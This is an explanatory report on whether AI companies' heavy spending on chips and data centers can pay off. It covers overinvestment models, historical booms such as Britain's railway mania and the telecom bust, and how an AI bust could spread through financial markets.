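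Electricity is a more immediate constraint. A chip that waits a year for a grid connection may lose a fifth of its useful life. In the example, the owner would have to recover $700 billion in four years instead of five, which raises the threshold from $310 billion to $345 billion, before counting the return it owes for the idle year. The BIS adds that shortages can worsen overinvestment, because companies sign long contracts to secure capacity and remain bound by them if demand is lower than expected.

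### Falling prices and cheap rivals

Lower prices can bring the AI industry more customers, as AI companies often argue, but they can also hurt the owner of an existing chip, because that chip can do only so much work. If a chip earns $100 in its first year and the price of its work falls by 30% a year, it earns $277 over five years instead of $500. New customers mostly help whoever owns the newer chips. Better software can offset part of the loss by getting more work out of older chips.

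Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices. Fortune (2026) reported in June that companies were turning to cheap Chinese ones, and that Microsoft was considering them as alternatives to Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. The article cites Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, who compares AI to the airline business, which has high expenses, intense competition and small margins.

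The comparison fits the labs better than the cloud companies. If a bank replaces Claude with a free model, Anthropic loses a customer, but the bank still needs chips to run the replacement. The cloud company loses revenue only if the new model needs fewer chips or the bank runs it on its own machines.

Customers' bills can rise even as prices fall, because AI agents work through many steps and process far more text than a chatbot does. The Bank of England warns that this could make some uses too expensive for wide adoption. Microsoft has begun moving its Copilot Cowork agent to usage-based pricing. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, said some users were completing hundreds of tasks a week and that costs could "go very high".

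### How quickly will businesses pay?

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). More than half of the firms had invested in AI, but many smaller ones were only starting. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, executives attributed an average productivity gain of 1.8% to AI in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026.

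The median firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. The average was $8.3 million, because a few very large companies spend far more. If a firm with a $20 million payroll became 3% more productive, it would gain about $600,000 worth of work a year, so it could afford to spend many times the median amount. But the executives estimated these gains themselves, and competition may keep AI companies from charging close to what their products are worth.

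There is a similar gap between individual tasks and the whole economy. The BIS reports that studies of particular tasks often find time savings of 20–50%, while estimates of the effect on overall productivity growth are usually below 1%. Firms have to reorganize their work before they can use the time they save. According to Soto and colleagues, new general-purpose technologies usually bring better and cheaper products first, then investment and adoption, and finally measurable productivity gains. A chip bought in 2026 may be obsolete before a slow customer sees those gains.

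### What optimists and skeptics expect

Growing five- or sixfold in four years means growing by 50–57% a year. Optimists can point out that Anthropic grew twelvefold in a year, while computing power was scarce and models kept improving. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, told the Richmond Fed that AI was creating "the potential to have massive productivity gains and a lot more wealth".

The most optimistic view is that AI will do whole jobs, so its potential market includes wages as well as software budgets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Their combined output would be $52 trillion, compared with about $31.5 trillion for the US economy. If AI companies collected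 a tenth of that $52 trillion, they could meet most of the thresholds above.

Skeptics doubt that the revenue will arrive in time. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) call AI a financial bubble and the revenue it needs "implausibly large". They expect investors to lose patience and the bubble to either burst or slowly deflate. However, Cummings also told Peck that there would be "trillions of dollars of profits that are up for grabs", but not as soon as the investments require.

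Zitron is harsher, arguing that the new chips earn hardly any revenue except what Anthropic and OpenAI pay to use them. Anthropic's customers now cover its running costs, so this worry is less reasonable than it was in 2025. Bernstein and Cummings's argument about timing is much harder to answer, because even rapid revenue growth may come too late to repay what companies have already spent on chips.

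### What the companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter instead assume that the hyperscalers are investing sensibly and calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify the spending.

They start with the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022. If that investment only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment. In the model, a company whose equipment becomes twice as productive wants twice as much of it. The companies would then have to buy the additional equipment and, every year, replace a quarter of the larger total.

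Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies to invest $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027. The investment would lose money if productivity rose by a factor of less than about 2.7.

The result depends partly on a forecast that spending will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, which no company has confirmed. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the factor would be about 2.4. If each company's spending has to pay off separately, the factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle, the weakest borrower of the five, is investing the most relative to its size.

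The model then allows for two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. Depending on how many occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. Even the lowest figure is far above economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

The calculation assumes that the investment will pay off, so it isn't evidence that it will. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they measure the productivity gain that managers expect, and managers can be wrong. Rivals may also overspend together because each hopes to win the same customers. The factor of 2.7 is most useful as a measure of how much has to go right for the investment to pay off.

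### What share prices imply

The BIS did a similar calculation with share prices. For the 30 largest companies in each of the main US, European and Japanese stock indexes, it worked out the long-run earnings growth needed to justify their share prices in March 2026. For the largest companies, the required growth was well above recent historical growth, and often above even the rapid growth that some technology firms had achieved in their fairly short histories.

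Shareholders' long-run return is roughly the dividend yield (annual dividends divided by share price) plus the growth rate of dividends. According to Wachter and Wachter, the dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was 1.06% in May 2026. If investors want about 8% a year after inflation, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year, which would double them about every decade. The US economy has grown much more slowly, and dividends can't outgrow the economy forever.

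But if investors accept a 5% return, dividends need to grow by only 4%. The BIS found that investors in the largest US stocks have accepted less compensation for risk since the pandemic, so high share prices don't come only from faith in AI. The Bank of England also found that US shares looked expensive even without the 30 main AI stocks.

An August 2026 ECB blog post argues that investors should expect a correction even if current valuations are rational. For example, if a share has a 20% chance of being worth $1,000 and an 80% chance of being worth $50, a fair price is $240, but someone who buys at that price will probably lose almost 80% of their money.

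### Is AI a bubble?

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) defines a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash flows can't justify. It proposes measuring this as the gap between the logarithms of an asset's price and its estimated value. A share with a price of $150 and an estimated value of $100 has a gap of about 0.41. A more optimistic growth forecast might raise the estimate to $150, which would eliminate the gap.

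Wang and Chen recommend combining this result with other evidence because it depends so heavily on the forecast. They would test whether prices are rising explosively, measure hype and new share sales, and check whether capex is paying for itself. They would also examine each part of the industry separately, since chip makers could be fairly priced while software start-ups are not.

They concluded in May 2026 that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the most bubble-like prices in private model developers, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data center projects. Prices of the largest listed infrastructure companies are better supported by actual revenue and high margins. This is a judgment based on existing evidence, since the paper is mainly about designing the tests. Anthropic's rapid growth since then has strengthened the case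 for at least one model developer, but its share price has also risen.

### Why a useful technology can be a poor investment

The BIS compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more money than it could repay. Each boom ended in a fall in investment and a recession, but people kept using the canals, railways, power lines and websites.

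Customers can receive most of the benefit from AI. If AI saves a law firm $1 million a year and three labs offer equally good models, competition may push the price down to $50,000. The firm would then keep $950,000, but may have to pass much of that on to its own clients.

A later owner can also profit from a data center that lost money for its builder. Suppose a company builds one for $1 billion, but prices then fall, so it will earn only $150 million a year after running costs for the next five years, too little for the builder to recover its money. If the builder goes bankrupt and another company buys the data center for $400 million, the buyer collects $750 million, which is $350 million more than it paid. Customers get the same service throughout, but the builder's shareholders lose everything and its lenders have only $400 million to share.

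## Do companies racing to lead in AI invest too much?

A data center that bankrupts its builder can still be useful to others, so investors' losses don't prove that companies built too much. But competition can cause waste, because companies build data centers partly to take customers from each other, and spending for that purpose adds little to what the industry as a whole can sell.

An economist at the Bank for International Settlements estimates that the AI race has pushed investment to about 1.5 times the efficient level. In a model from MIT, an overpriced boom can still leave an economy permanently richer. Britain's railway mania and the telecom boom of the 1990s wasted a lot of money but left useful networks. AI will probably leave less behind, because most of the money for a data center goes to chips that last only a few years.

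### A contest for a fixed prize

In economics, a contest is a competition in which everyone pays to take part and the losers don't get their money back. In a simple version, n companies spend money to win shares of a prize worth V, and each company's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. If a company spends x and all of them together spend X, its profit is:

*V × (x ÷ X) − x*

Each company raises its spending until another dollar would win it only one more dollar of the prize. If n equal companies compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n−1)/n². With five companies and a prize of 100, each spends 16, wins 20 and keeps a profit of 4. Together they spend 80.

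The companies would all earn more if they agreed to spend less. If each spent 8, each would still win 20 and would keep 12. But one company could then triple its spending to 24, win 43% of the prize and keep about 19. The others would have to respond, so the agreement would be hard to maintain.

The companies also have to spend before they know what the prize is worth. If it turns out to be worth 50 instead of 100, the five companies together lose 30, because they have spent 80. The table shows how the result depends on the number of companies.

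| Companies | Each spends | Total spending | Group profit if the prize is 100 | Group profit if the prize is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | -16.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | -30 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | -40 |

The more companies compete, the less the prize can shrink before they lose money as a group. Two companies break even if the prize halves, while five lose money once it falls by more than 20%.

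In this contest, a company does best by spending nothing if its rivals together spend 100 or more. Heavy investment therefore isn't quite the "dominant choice" for any large AI firm, as Goswami (2026) calls it in *The AI Investment Cycle*, because in game theory a dominant choice is best whatever rivals do. Goswami is right that each company can be acting sensibly while the group overspends, but a weaker company may also have good reason to drop out.

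This contest is an illustration, not the BIS model. Its prize is fixed, so the companies could share the same 100 while spending almost nothing. Real AI investment also creates products that people want, so some of it is worthwhile.

### The BIS estimate

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models AI companies competing for a few dominant positions and compares what they invest with what AI's benefits to society would justify. The model's parameters are based on company accounts and disclosed deals. This is a BIS working paper, so the views are the author's and not necessarily those of the BIS.

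Under fairly cautious assumptions, the companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. If the ratio applied to all of it, the efficient amount would be about $490 billion and the remaining third, about $240 billion, would be excess. This is only a rough guide to scale, since the plans include some spending unrelated to AI.

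The ratio rises to about three where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. Suppose the industry doubles its computing capacity and has to cut prices to sell it all. If a 30% cut is enough, revenue rises by 40%. If it takes a 50% cut, revenue stays the same, even though the companies have paid for twice the capacity. Each company may still want to build, because its rivals' new capacity will push prices down whether or not it joins in.

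**Early commitment.** Companies also build sooner than they otherwise would, to get a head start. Suppose two companies can each spend $10 billion on a data center that is equally likely to earn $16 billion or $6 billion. Building now gives an average profit of $1 billion. Waiting a year to see how useful AI becomes would give an average profit of $3 billion, because a company could skip the project if it would earn only $6 billion. But if its rival builds first and takes the market, the company that waited earns nothing. So both build now, and if the data centers earn only $6 billion, each company loses $4 billion that it could have avoided losing. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that this rush makes a bust more likely.

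**Debt and fire sales.** Borrowing makes the losses larger. Imagine a neocloud buys chips for $10 billion, and bad news reduces what the chips can earn to $7 billion. With no debt, it keeps the chips and loses $3 billion. If it put in only $2 billion of its own and owes $8 billion that it can't refinance, it has to sell. The most likely buyers are other AI companies, which are short of cash for the same reason, so the chips sell for only $4 billion. The neocloud loses its $2 billion and its lenders lose $4 billion.

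Part of that $6 billion loss is a gain for the buyer, who pays $4 billion for chips that will earn $7 billion. But the low price also hurts companies that weren't involved. Other lenders now have evidence that similar chips are worth less as collateral, so they may lend less to other neoclouds, which could force more sales. AI chips are especially exposed to this because few companies outside the industry can use them.

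**Circular stakes.** When suppliers buy shares in labs, the labs can commit to more computing power than their customer revenue would allow. These stakes also spread losses, because a supplier that loses money when one lab fails has less to support its other customers.

Rungcharoenkitkul also found that one company's failure could spread to others through these financial links more easily in a concentrated network. For example, a lab's failure might cost its suppliers $50 billion. If one supplier with $40 billion of its own capital bears the whole loss, it fails too and passes $10 billion on to its lenders. If five such suppliers split the loss evenly, each loses $10 billion and survives.

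The real network has both strong and weak members. Alphabet and Microsoft could cover very large losses with profits from their other businesses, while Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI's contracts. The BIS says the engineering and construction contractors that build data centers have comparatively weak balance sheets. A cut in hyperscalers' spending could bankrupt some of these contractors even if every hyperscaler stayed healthy.

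In the model, overinvestment makes the industry vulnerable to disappointment, but the boom can continue if AI turns out to be very productive. The model doesn't show that AI will disappoint, so *The AI investment race is building its own bust* (Hsiao, 2026) slightly overstates these findings when it describes them as a race that creates its own collapse.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The model assumes that a few winners will take most of the market. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) consider a similar outcome the most likely. They expect switching to be so costly for customers that the established groups of companies could keep their lead even after better alternatives appear, and they compare this to Google's position in search.

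Cheap open-weight models are evidence against that assumption. If businesses can switch models easily, there may be no lasting prize to win. But companies will still overspend if they believe there is one. They would then bear the costs of the race and find that competition had reduced even the winner's profits.

The model's numbers also depend on announced deals, which can change. Counting Nvidia's original $100 billion plan for OpenAI would overstate the link between the two companies. Undisclosed guarantees would make companies look less closely linked than they are.

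Companies racing to lead in AI can keep every chip busy and still waste much of the work, so long queues to rent AI chips don't rule out overbuilding. If five labs each spend $10 billion training similar models, all their chips are in use, but two or three of the models might have served customers almost as well. Much of a lab's spending on computing goes to research and training, some of which produces new knowledge and some of which repeats what rivals are doing.

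Racing may also cause harm that doesn't appear in any company's accounts. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In the model, companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Suppose the race creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every company 100, including those that stay out. A company that stays out expects to lose 10. A company that joins expects to lose only 6, because it also expects a profit of 4. Every company therefore joins, although all of them would be better off if nobody raced. Counting this risk would lower the efficient level of investment.

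### Benefits that companies don't collect

The most important argument that companies invest too little is that they collect only part of the value they create, since competition can leave most of it with their customers. They may therefore skip projects that would be worthwhile for society.

The BIS's annual report uses a related contest model to show how the industry's net surplus shrinks as companies invest more. The surplus can turn negative if AI is half as productive as companies expected and some of the financing unwinds. But the report defines the surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt service, which leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay. Rungcharoenkitkul's working paper compares investment with AI's social returns, which is the right comparison, but nobody can yet measure those returns well.

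Companies build too much when the revenue they take from rivals is greater than the benefit users get beyond what they pay, and too little when it is smaller. Suppose a $10 billion data center brings its owner $12 billion in revenue, of which $9 billion comes from rivals' customers. The industry's revenue rises by only $3 billion. If users gain another $2 billion beyond what they pay, the data center creates $5 billion of value, half of what it cost, although its owner makes a profit. If users gain $9 billion instead, it creates $12 billion of value and is worth building.

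Economists have studied both effects for decades. *The AI investment race* cites a 1986 paper by Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston, who showed that too many firms can enter a market when new firms mainly take business from existing ones. On the opposite effect, William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations.

If AI were anything like the inventions Nordhaus studied, the free benefits would easily outweigh the revenue that companies take from each other. But other people can copy and improve an invention, which they can't do with a data center. His result therefore supports spending on AI research more than building another cluster of chips to run a similar model, and it gives little indication of which of those the extra money now buys.

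### How a bubble could leave the economy richer

In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026), an MIT economist argues that investors can pay too much for AI companies, lose money when prices fall, and still leave the economy permanently better off. The process has five steps.

1. Investors become too optimistic about AI. They bid up the price of existing data centers and other capital until it is well above the cost of building more.
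2. Building becomes very profitable, so companies build faster.
3. AI does work that people used to do, and more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. They save more of it than workers would.
4. The extra saving eventually lowers interest rates, which makes it affordable to keep a larger stock of capital.
5. Investors learn that they were too optimistic, and prices fall. If companies have built enough by then, the capital remains. If they haven't, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it started.

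The economy could support much more capital, but investors with accurate expectations would never start this process. Returns along the way are too low to justify the high prices that would make companies build that capital, so the economy passes the tipping point only if investors' expectations are wrong.

With the illustrative numbers in Caballero's appendix, the model has two states in which the economy can settle.

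| | Low-capital economy | High-capital economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 131 |
| Output | 100 | 110 |
| Wages | 100 | 103 |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 62% |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The tipping point is about 111. These numbers show how workers can earn more while receiving a smaller share of the economy's output. They are not estimates for any real economy.

In the model, high prices can't last. Capital grows each year by 0.4 × ln(q) − 0.05, where q is the price of existing capital divided by the cost of building it. Growth is zero when q is about 1.13, so q must return to that level in both states. If q were 1.18, capital would grow by 1.6% a year and take almost seven years to reach the tipping point. To pay for the construction, capital owners would at first have to cut their consumption by about 60%.

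The optimism therefore has to last long enough to finance the transition. In the model, if nothing confirms investors' belief in an extra return, it fades according to x ÷ (1 + ht), where x is the initial belief, h is how quickly investors learn and t is time in years. Investors who start by expecting an extra 6 percentage points still expect 3 after four years if h is 0.25, but only 1.2 if h is 1. So a weaker belief can finance a transition that a stronger one can't, if it fades more slowly.

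The model offers limited reassurance about failed booms because it leaves out some of the harm they can do. Workers in the model can't end up worse off than they started, because there is no unemployment and they own no shares. The model also has no lenders who might go unpaid. The BIS notes that the investment booms it studied ended in recessions, which do hurt workers. Rungcharoenkitkul's model includes debt and forced sales, so it is a better guide to the cost of a failed boom.

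The two models are compatible in other respects. Rungcharoenkitkul asks whether companies invest more than AI's benefits justify, while Caballero asks whether the economy can gain from investors' mistakes. Even Caballero finds that a smaller, steadier push would reach the high-capital economy with less sacrifice than optimism, which has to start out stronger because it fades.

The two models suggest different views of a very large boom. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, a larger boom leads to a deeper bust, while in Caballero's, a boom leaves nothing behind if it stops too early. Past booms offer some evidence on which effect matters more.

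### Britain's railway mania

Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* reports that AI investment is on track to surpass earlier technology booms, but that depends on the measure. The BIS's chart comparing the booms divides each year's investment by its level just before the boom. It uses the capital spending of a few hyperscalers for AI, and all private fixed investment in the United States for the 1920s. A few companies can multiply their spending much more easily than a whole economy can, so the chart makes the AI boom look larger. Relative to the size of the economy, the railway mania was larger than the AI boom.

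British railway companies spent about £44 million on construction in 1847, roughly 7% of national income. Hundreds of promoters had raced to submit plans before a deadline in November 1845, and many proposed lines between the same towns. Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new railway between 1844 and 1847, including about 4,500 miles in 1846.

Shareholders provided most of the money, but not all at once. An investor typically paid about 10% of a share's price as a deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it. Someone with £100 could therefore sign up for £1,000 of shares. When the companies asked for the rest, many investors had to sell shares or other property to pay.

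British railway share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by about two thirds by 1850. Construction kept rising until 1847, partly because investors had already promised the money. Promoters never built about a third of the lines Parliament approved during the mania, but the rest came to more than 6,000 miles, equal to more than half of Britain's network today.

The mania's early commitments, duplicated lines and large losses fit Rungcharoenkitkul's account of a race well. The mania also fits Caballero's claim that capital can outlast the prices that financed it. In one respect, it went better than Caballero's model would suggest, because investors' promises kept construction going after the optimism faded. AI companies' purchase commitments could have the same effect, but they would also force companies to keep paying for capacity they no longer wanted.

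It is much less clear that Britain needed a mania to get its railways. Belgium's government began planning and building a national network in the 1830s without a mania. British companies would probably have built the most useful lines anyway, but more slowly.

### The telecom and dot-com boom

American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after a 1996 law opened their markets to competition, or about 1% of US GDP a year. They borrowed most of the money, and suppliers such as Lucent lent to their own customers. Many companies planned for internet traffic to double every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. Several built fiber-optic cables along the same routes, each hoping to carry a large share of the traffic.

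Most of the new fiber was still unused in 2002, and the price of sending data had collapsed. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy that January with about $12 billion of debt. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million. The new owner could charge much less than the builders had planned and still make money.

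Internet companies, or dot-coms, mostly raised money by selling shares. The Nasdaq index, which included many of them, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. But a company without debt can't default, and many of those who lost money were shareholders who knew they were taking a risk. The telecom companies' failures also hurt banks and bondholders.

The late-1990s technology boom as a whole created real value, although INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* says that suppliers and customers propped up each other's share prices "without generating any real value". Digital technology nearly doubled US productivity growth in the late 1990s, to 2.5%, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2025). The fiber laid during the boom also became useful later, when cheap capacity helped video and online services spread.

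Both models again explain part of what happened. Telecom companies laid more fiber than customers would pay for, and debt made the losses worse. Users then benefited from networks that the original investors had paid for but mostly couldn't profit from. But companies could have laid much of that fiber several years later, when people needed it, so the main benefit of the boom was that the fiber arrived early.

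### Why AI would leave less behind

| | British railways | Telecom and dot-coms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment at its height | About 7% of national income | About 1% of US GDP a year for telecom networks | About 2% of US GDP in 2026 |
| Main source of money | Shareholders, in installments | Debt for networks, shares for dot-coms | Companies' own cash, with growing debt |
| Fall in share prices | About two thirds | 78% (Nasdaq) | None on that scale so far |
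| Main assets | Track, tunnels and stations | Fiber, equipment and software | Chips, buildings, power connections and software |

The AI boom has two advantages over the telecom boom. Its largest investors have very profitable businesses, and customers are already using the chips, whereas most of the telecom fiber was idle from the start. Its main disadvantage is that its most expensive assets don't last.

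Kshirsagar and Chen argue that the short life of AI chips prevents the kind of recovery that followed the telecom bust, when new companies bought long-lived networks cheaply. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment, and stands idle for five years. If the equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 20, the campus keeps about a quarter of its original value. A fiber cable that lasts 25 years would keep 80%. CITP Blog's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of AI chips at only one to three years, though other evidence is mixed.

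New owners could still benefit if they bought the chips quickly. A university or start-up that bought two-year-old chips at a tenth of their original price could do a lot with them, but it would have only a few years to use them and would need to pay for the electricity.

Short chip lifetimes also help the companies that survive. Unused fiber kept prices low for years because it didn't wear out. Surplus chips would become obsolete much sooner, so the remaining cloud companies could raise prices or start building again within a few years.

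In Caballero's model, a lasting gain is harder to achieve when capital wears out faster. In his example, capital loses 5% of its value a year. If the rate is 6% and nothing else changes, the high-capital economy can't be sustained, because maintaining so much capital costs more than it earns. The example happens to be close to that limit, and more productive AI would make the high-capital economy sustainable again. But chips that last four years lose about 25% of their value a year, so an economy that relied on them would need much higher returns to keep replacing them.

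The buildings and power connections would last longer, as would better software, new training methods and the skills of the people who developed them. Those could be AI's closest equivalent to the railway lines. Companies need chips to use that knowledge, but they don't need to keep buying them to preserve it. If a failed lab had kept its methods secret, some of the knowledge would be lost to everyone else.

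## Could an AI bust become a financial crisis?

The dot-com bust wiped out trillions of dollars of wealth without causing a financial crisis, and an AI bust could do the same. A crisis would probably also require indebted investors who had to sell, lenders who turned away sound businesses, or trouble in government bond markets. Central banks became more worried about these dangers during 2026, but they described a crisis as a risk and did not forecast one.

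### A market fall, a recession and a crisis

When share prices fall, shareholders become poorer on paper, but sometimes there is little other effect. US shares lost about a fifth of their value in one day in October 1987, and the economy kept growing.

In a recession, output and employment fall across the economy for months. The United States had one in 2001, after the dot-com bust. Output barely fell, but unemployment rose from about 4% in 2000 to 6% in 2003.

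In a systemic crisis, banks and other financial firms stop doing their ordinary work. A healthy company can't renew a loan because its bank is short of money, so it cuts jobs even though its customers are still buying. In the crisis that began in 2007, US output fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%.

The Bank of England said in July 2026 that the risk of a sharp fall in share prices was high, but that such a fall on its own would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. The danger to the financial system depends on how the losses spread.

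### Household wealth

Economists often estimate that a household cuts its yearly spending by 2 to 5 cents for each dollar of wealth it loses. If American households owned $50 trillion of shares and prices fell by 45%, they would lose $22.5 trillion. At 3 cents per dollar, they would spend $675 billion less a year, or about 2% of US GDP.

This effect is probably larger than it used to be. Americans' shares have more than doubled in value relative to their income since 2010, according to the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report. But the richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of those shares, and rich people can lose a lot of money without changing how they live. Households may also ignore a fall that lasts only a few weeks.

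Losses would reach other countries too, since American companies make up about 64% of the global share index that the BIS cites.

### Index concentration and very large listings

By the Bank of England's count, AI companies made up around half of the S&P 500's value in June 2026, up from a quarter in 2022. This count is generous because it includes the full value of companies such as Alphabet, which still earns most of its money from advertising. The S&P 500 makes up around half the value of the world's listed shares.

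Even with this much concentration, a fall in AI shares alone could hardly bring the index down by 45%. If AI shares make up half the index and the other half holds steady, they would have to fall by 90%. The index would also fall by 45% if AI shares fell by 60% and all the others by 30%. A crash that large would therefore require most companies' shares to fall, which is plausible because other US shares are expensive too.

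Index funds spread the exposure to people who never decided to invest in AI. Euro-area investors are exposed mainly through their large holdings of US shares. For example, a German saver who puts €100 into a global index fund has about €64 in American shares and, if half of that is in AI companies, €32 in AI. An ECB study from November 2024 found evidence that such "passive" investing may make share prices move together more and increase concentration in the largest companies.

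The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic also raised concerns about financial stability, which Scommegna (2026) examined for the ECB's November review in *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing*. The ECB warned that a wave of large listings could be a sign of exuberance late in a boom and that markets were exposed to an abrupt sell-off, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Owners have good reason to sell shares when they think prices are high, and many internet companies went public shortly before the crash of 2000.

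Index funds have to buy shares in a newly listed company once it joins their index, whatever the price. Many indices count only the shares the public can trade. If Anthropic joined an index worth $60 trillion with $93.5 billion of tradable shares, a fund with $1 trillion would need to buy about $1.6 billion of them. If all $1.6 trillion of Anthropic's shares later became tradable, the fund would need to own about $26 billion and would have to sell other companies' shares to pay for the increase. Index funds also have a calming effect, because they don't sell in response to bad news. They sell only when their own investors withdraw money or the index changes.

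Alphabet raised just under $85 billion from such share sales in the second quarter of 2026, and the SpaceX and Anthropic listings bring the total to about $250 billion. The Bank of England saw a benefit in these sales, because a company that raises money this way needs less debt and is less likely to default. This is compatible with the ECB's concern, since new shares also leave savers more exposed to a fall in the company's share price.

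### Canceled orders and unpaid debts

A fall in share prices would do more harm if it led the hyperscalers to stop building data centers. Their spending provides much of the revenue of chip makers, equipment suppliers and construction firms, so a cut would reduce sales at all of them within months.

Suppliers with debt would be in the most trouble, even though the hyperscalers that canceled their orders may still be making large profits. A contractor with $1 billion of yearly revenue might have running costs of $800 million and interest payments of $100 million, leaving $100 million. If orders fall by 30%, its revenue drops to $700 million. If it can cut its running costs only to $620 million, it has $80 million left to pay $100 million of interest.

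Lenders would then charge other borrowers more. The BIS reports that credit spreads usually widen when US shares fall, especially for weaker companies. It also reports that the cost of insuring some AI companies' debt against default had already risen by June 2026. If spreads widened by 3.5 percentage points, a hotel group that had to renew $100 million of loans would pay another $3.5 million a year, even if it had nothing to do with AI.

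The effect would build slowly because companies pay the higher rate only on new debt. Most debt for AI construction in the first half of 2026 had more than ten years to run, according to the Bank of England. A hyperscaler that lost access to the bond market would not have to repay its existing bonds early, but it would have to build less, and its suppliers would lose orders.

### Forced selling

Investors who borrow to buy shares can turn a moderate fall into a severe one. A hedge fund, which invests for wealthy clients and institutions, might have $1 billion of its own money, borrow $3 billion and buy $4 billion of chip makers' shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $400 million. Its shares are now worth $3.6 billion, six times the $600 million it has left of its own money. To get back to the original four times, it has to sell $1.2 billion of shares, which pushes prices down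 further.

In general, an investor who wants to keep holdings at *L* times its own money has to sell:

*(L − 1) × loss*

An investor without debt has an *L* of 1 and doesn't have to sell anything.

Hedge funds' borrowing against shares was at a record high in mid-2026. The Bank of England reported that it had grown by around 40% in a year and that funds had concentrated their holdings in sectors such as semiconductors. Most of the lenders are large banks. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse.

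Leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs) do something similar for ordinary investors. A typical one promises twice the daily return of a share or index, so it has to sell after every fall to keep its borrowing in proportion to its assets. These funds held around $200 billion in the United States, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary share ETFs. If they all promised twice the daily return and every share fell by 10% in a day, they would need to sell about $40 billion of shares, much of it near the close of trading.

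A fund that can't easily sell its AI shares may sell government bonds instead, which would spread the stress to a market that had no bad news of its own. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told members of parliament in July that leverage in share markets was connected to the banks because "the banking system is the ultimate provider of liquidity", according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

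### Private credit and insurers

Private credit funds have less need to sell quickly, since most of them lock in investors' money for years. Funds for ordinary savers are the weak point, because these investors can ask for some of their money back. The BIS found that these funds faced growing withdrawal requests in 2026, and that some had sold assets to meet them even though their contracts didn't require it.

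Direct lending funds, the main type of private credit fund, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The OECD's 2025 figure is probably higher because it measures new lending rather than whole portfolios.

Private credit could also lose money if AI succeeds. Funds have lent heavily to software companies, and new AI models may take those companies' customers. In early 2026, AI releases led investors to doubt the future of several software businesses. If AI disappoints, the same funds may instead lose money on their data center loans. These risks could partly offset each other, but a fund would suffer both losses if AI were good enough to ruin a software company but too unprofitable to pay for the data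 centers.

If private credit funds cut back their lending, small and medium-sized companies would be hurt most. These companies increasingly borrow from the funds, and they employ many people. Banks and insurers would also be affected, because banks lend to the funds and insurers invest in them.

Insurers can usually wait out a fall in prices, since most customers with a pension policy can't demand their money at once. But rules generally require an insurer to hold more capital against a bond after a rating agency downgrades it. If many insurers own the same data center bonds, a downgrade could lead them to sell at the same time.

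### Government debt

In most busts, investors sell shares and buy government bonds, which lowers interest rates and helps borrowers. Rates might fall less in an AI bust, because investors expect AI to help governments pay their debts and a bust could weaken that expectation.

The Bank of England warned that lower expectations of AI could push down the price of government bonds, especially in countries with high debts, because slower growth raises debt relative to GDP. If a government owes 100% of GDP at 4% interest, its economy also grows by 4% a year before subtracting inflation, and taxes cover all spending except interest, its debt stays at 100% of GDP. If growth falls to 3% and nothing else changes, the debt reaches about 110% of GDP after ten years.

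Bond markets are also more sensitive than they used to be. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), cited by the Bank, estimates that investors who respond strongly to prices hold at least half of the government debt of the United States, Japan, the euro area and the UK. These investors include hedge funds, many of which make similar trades with borrowed money.

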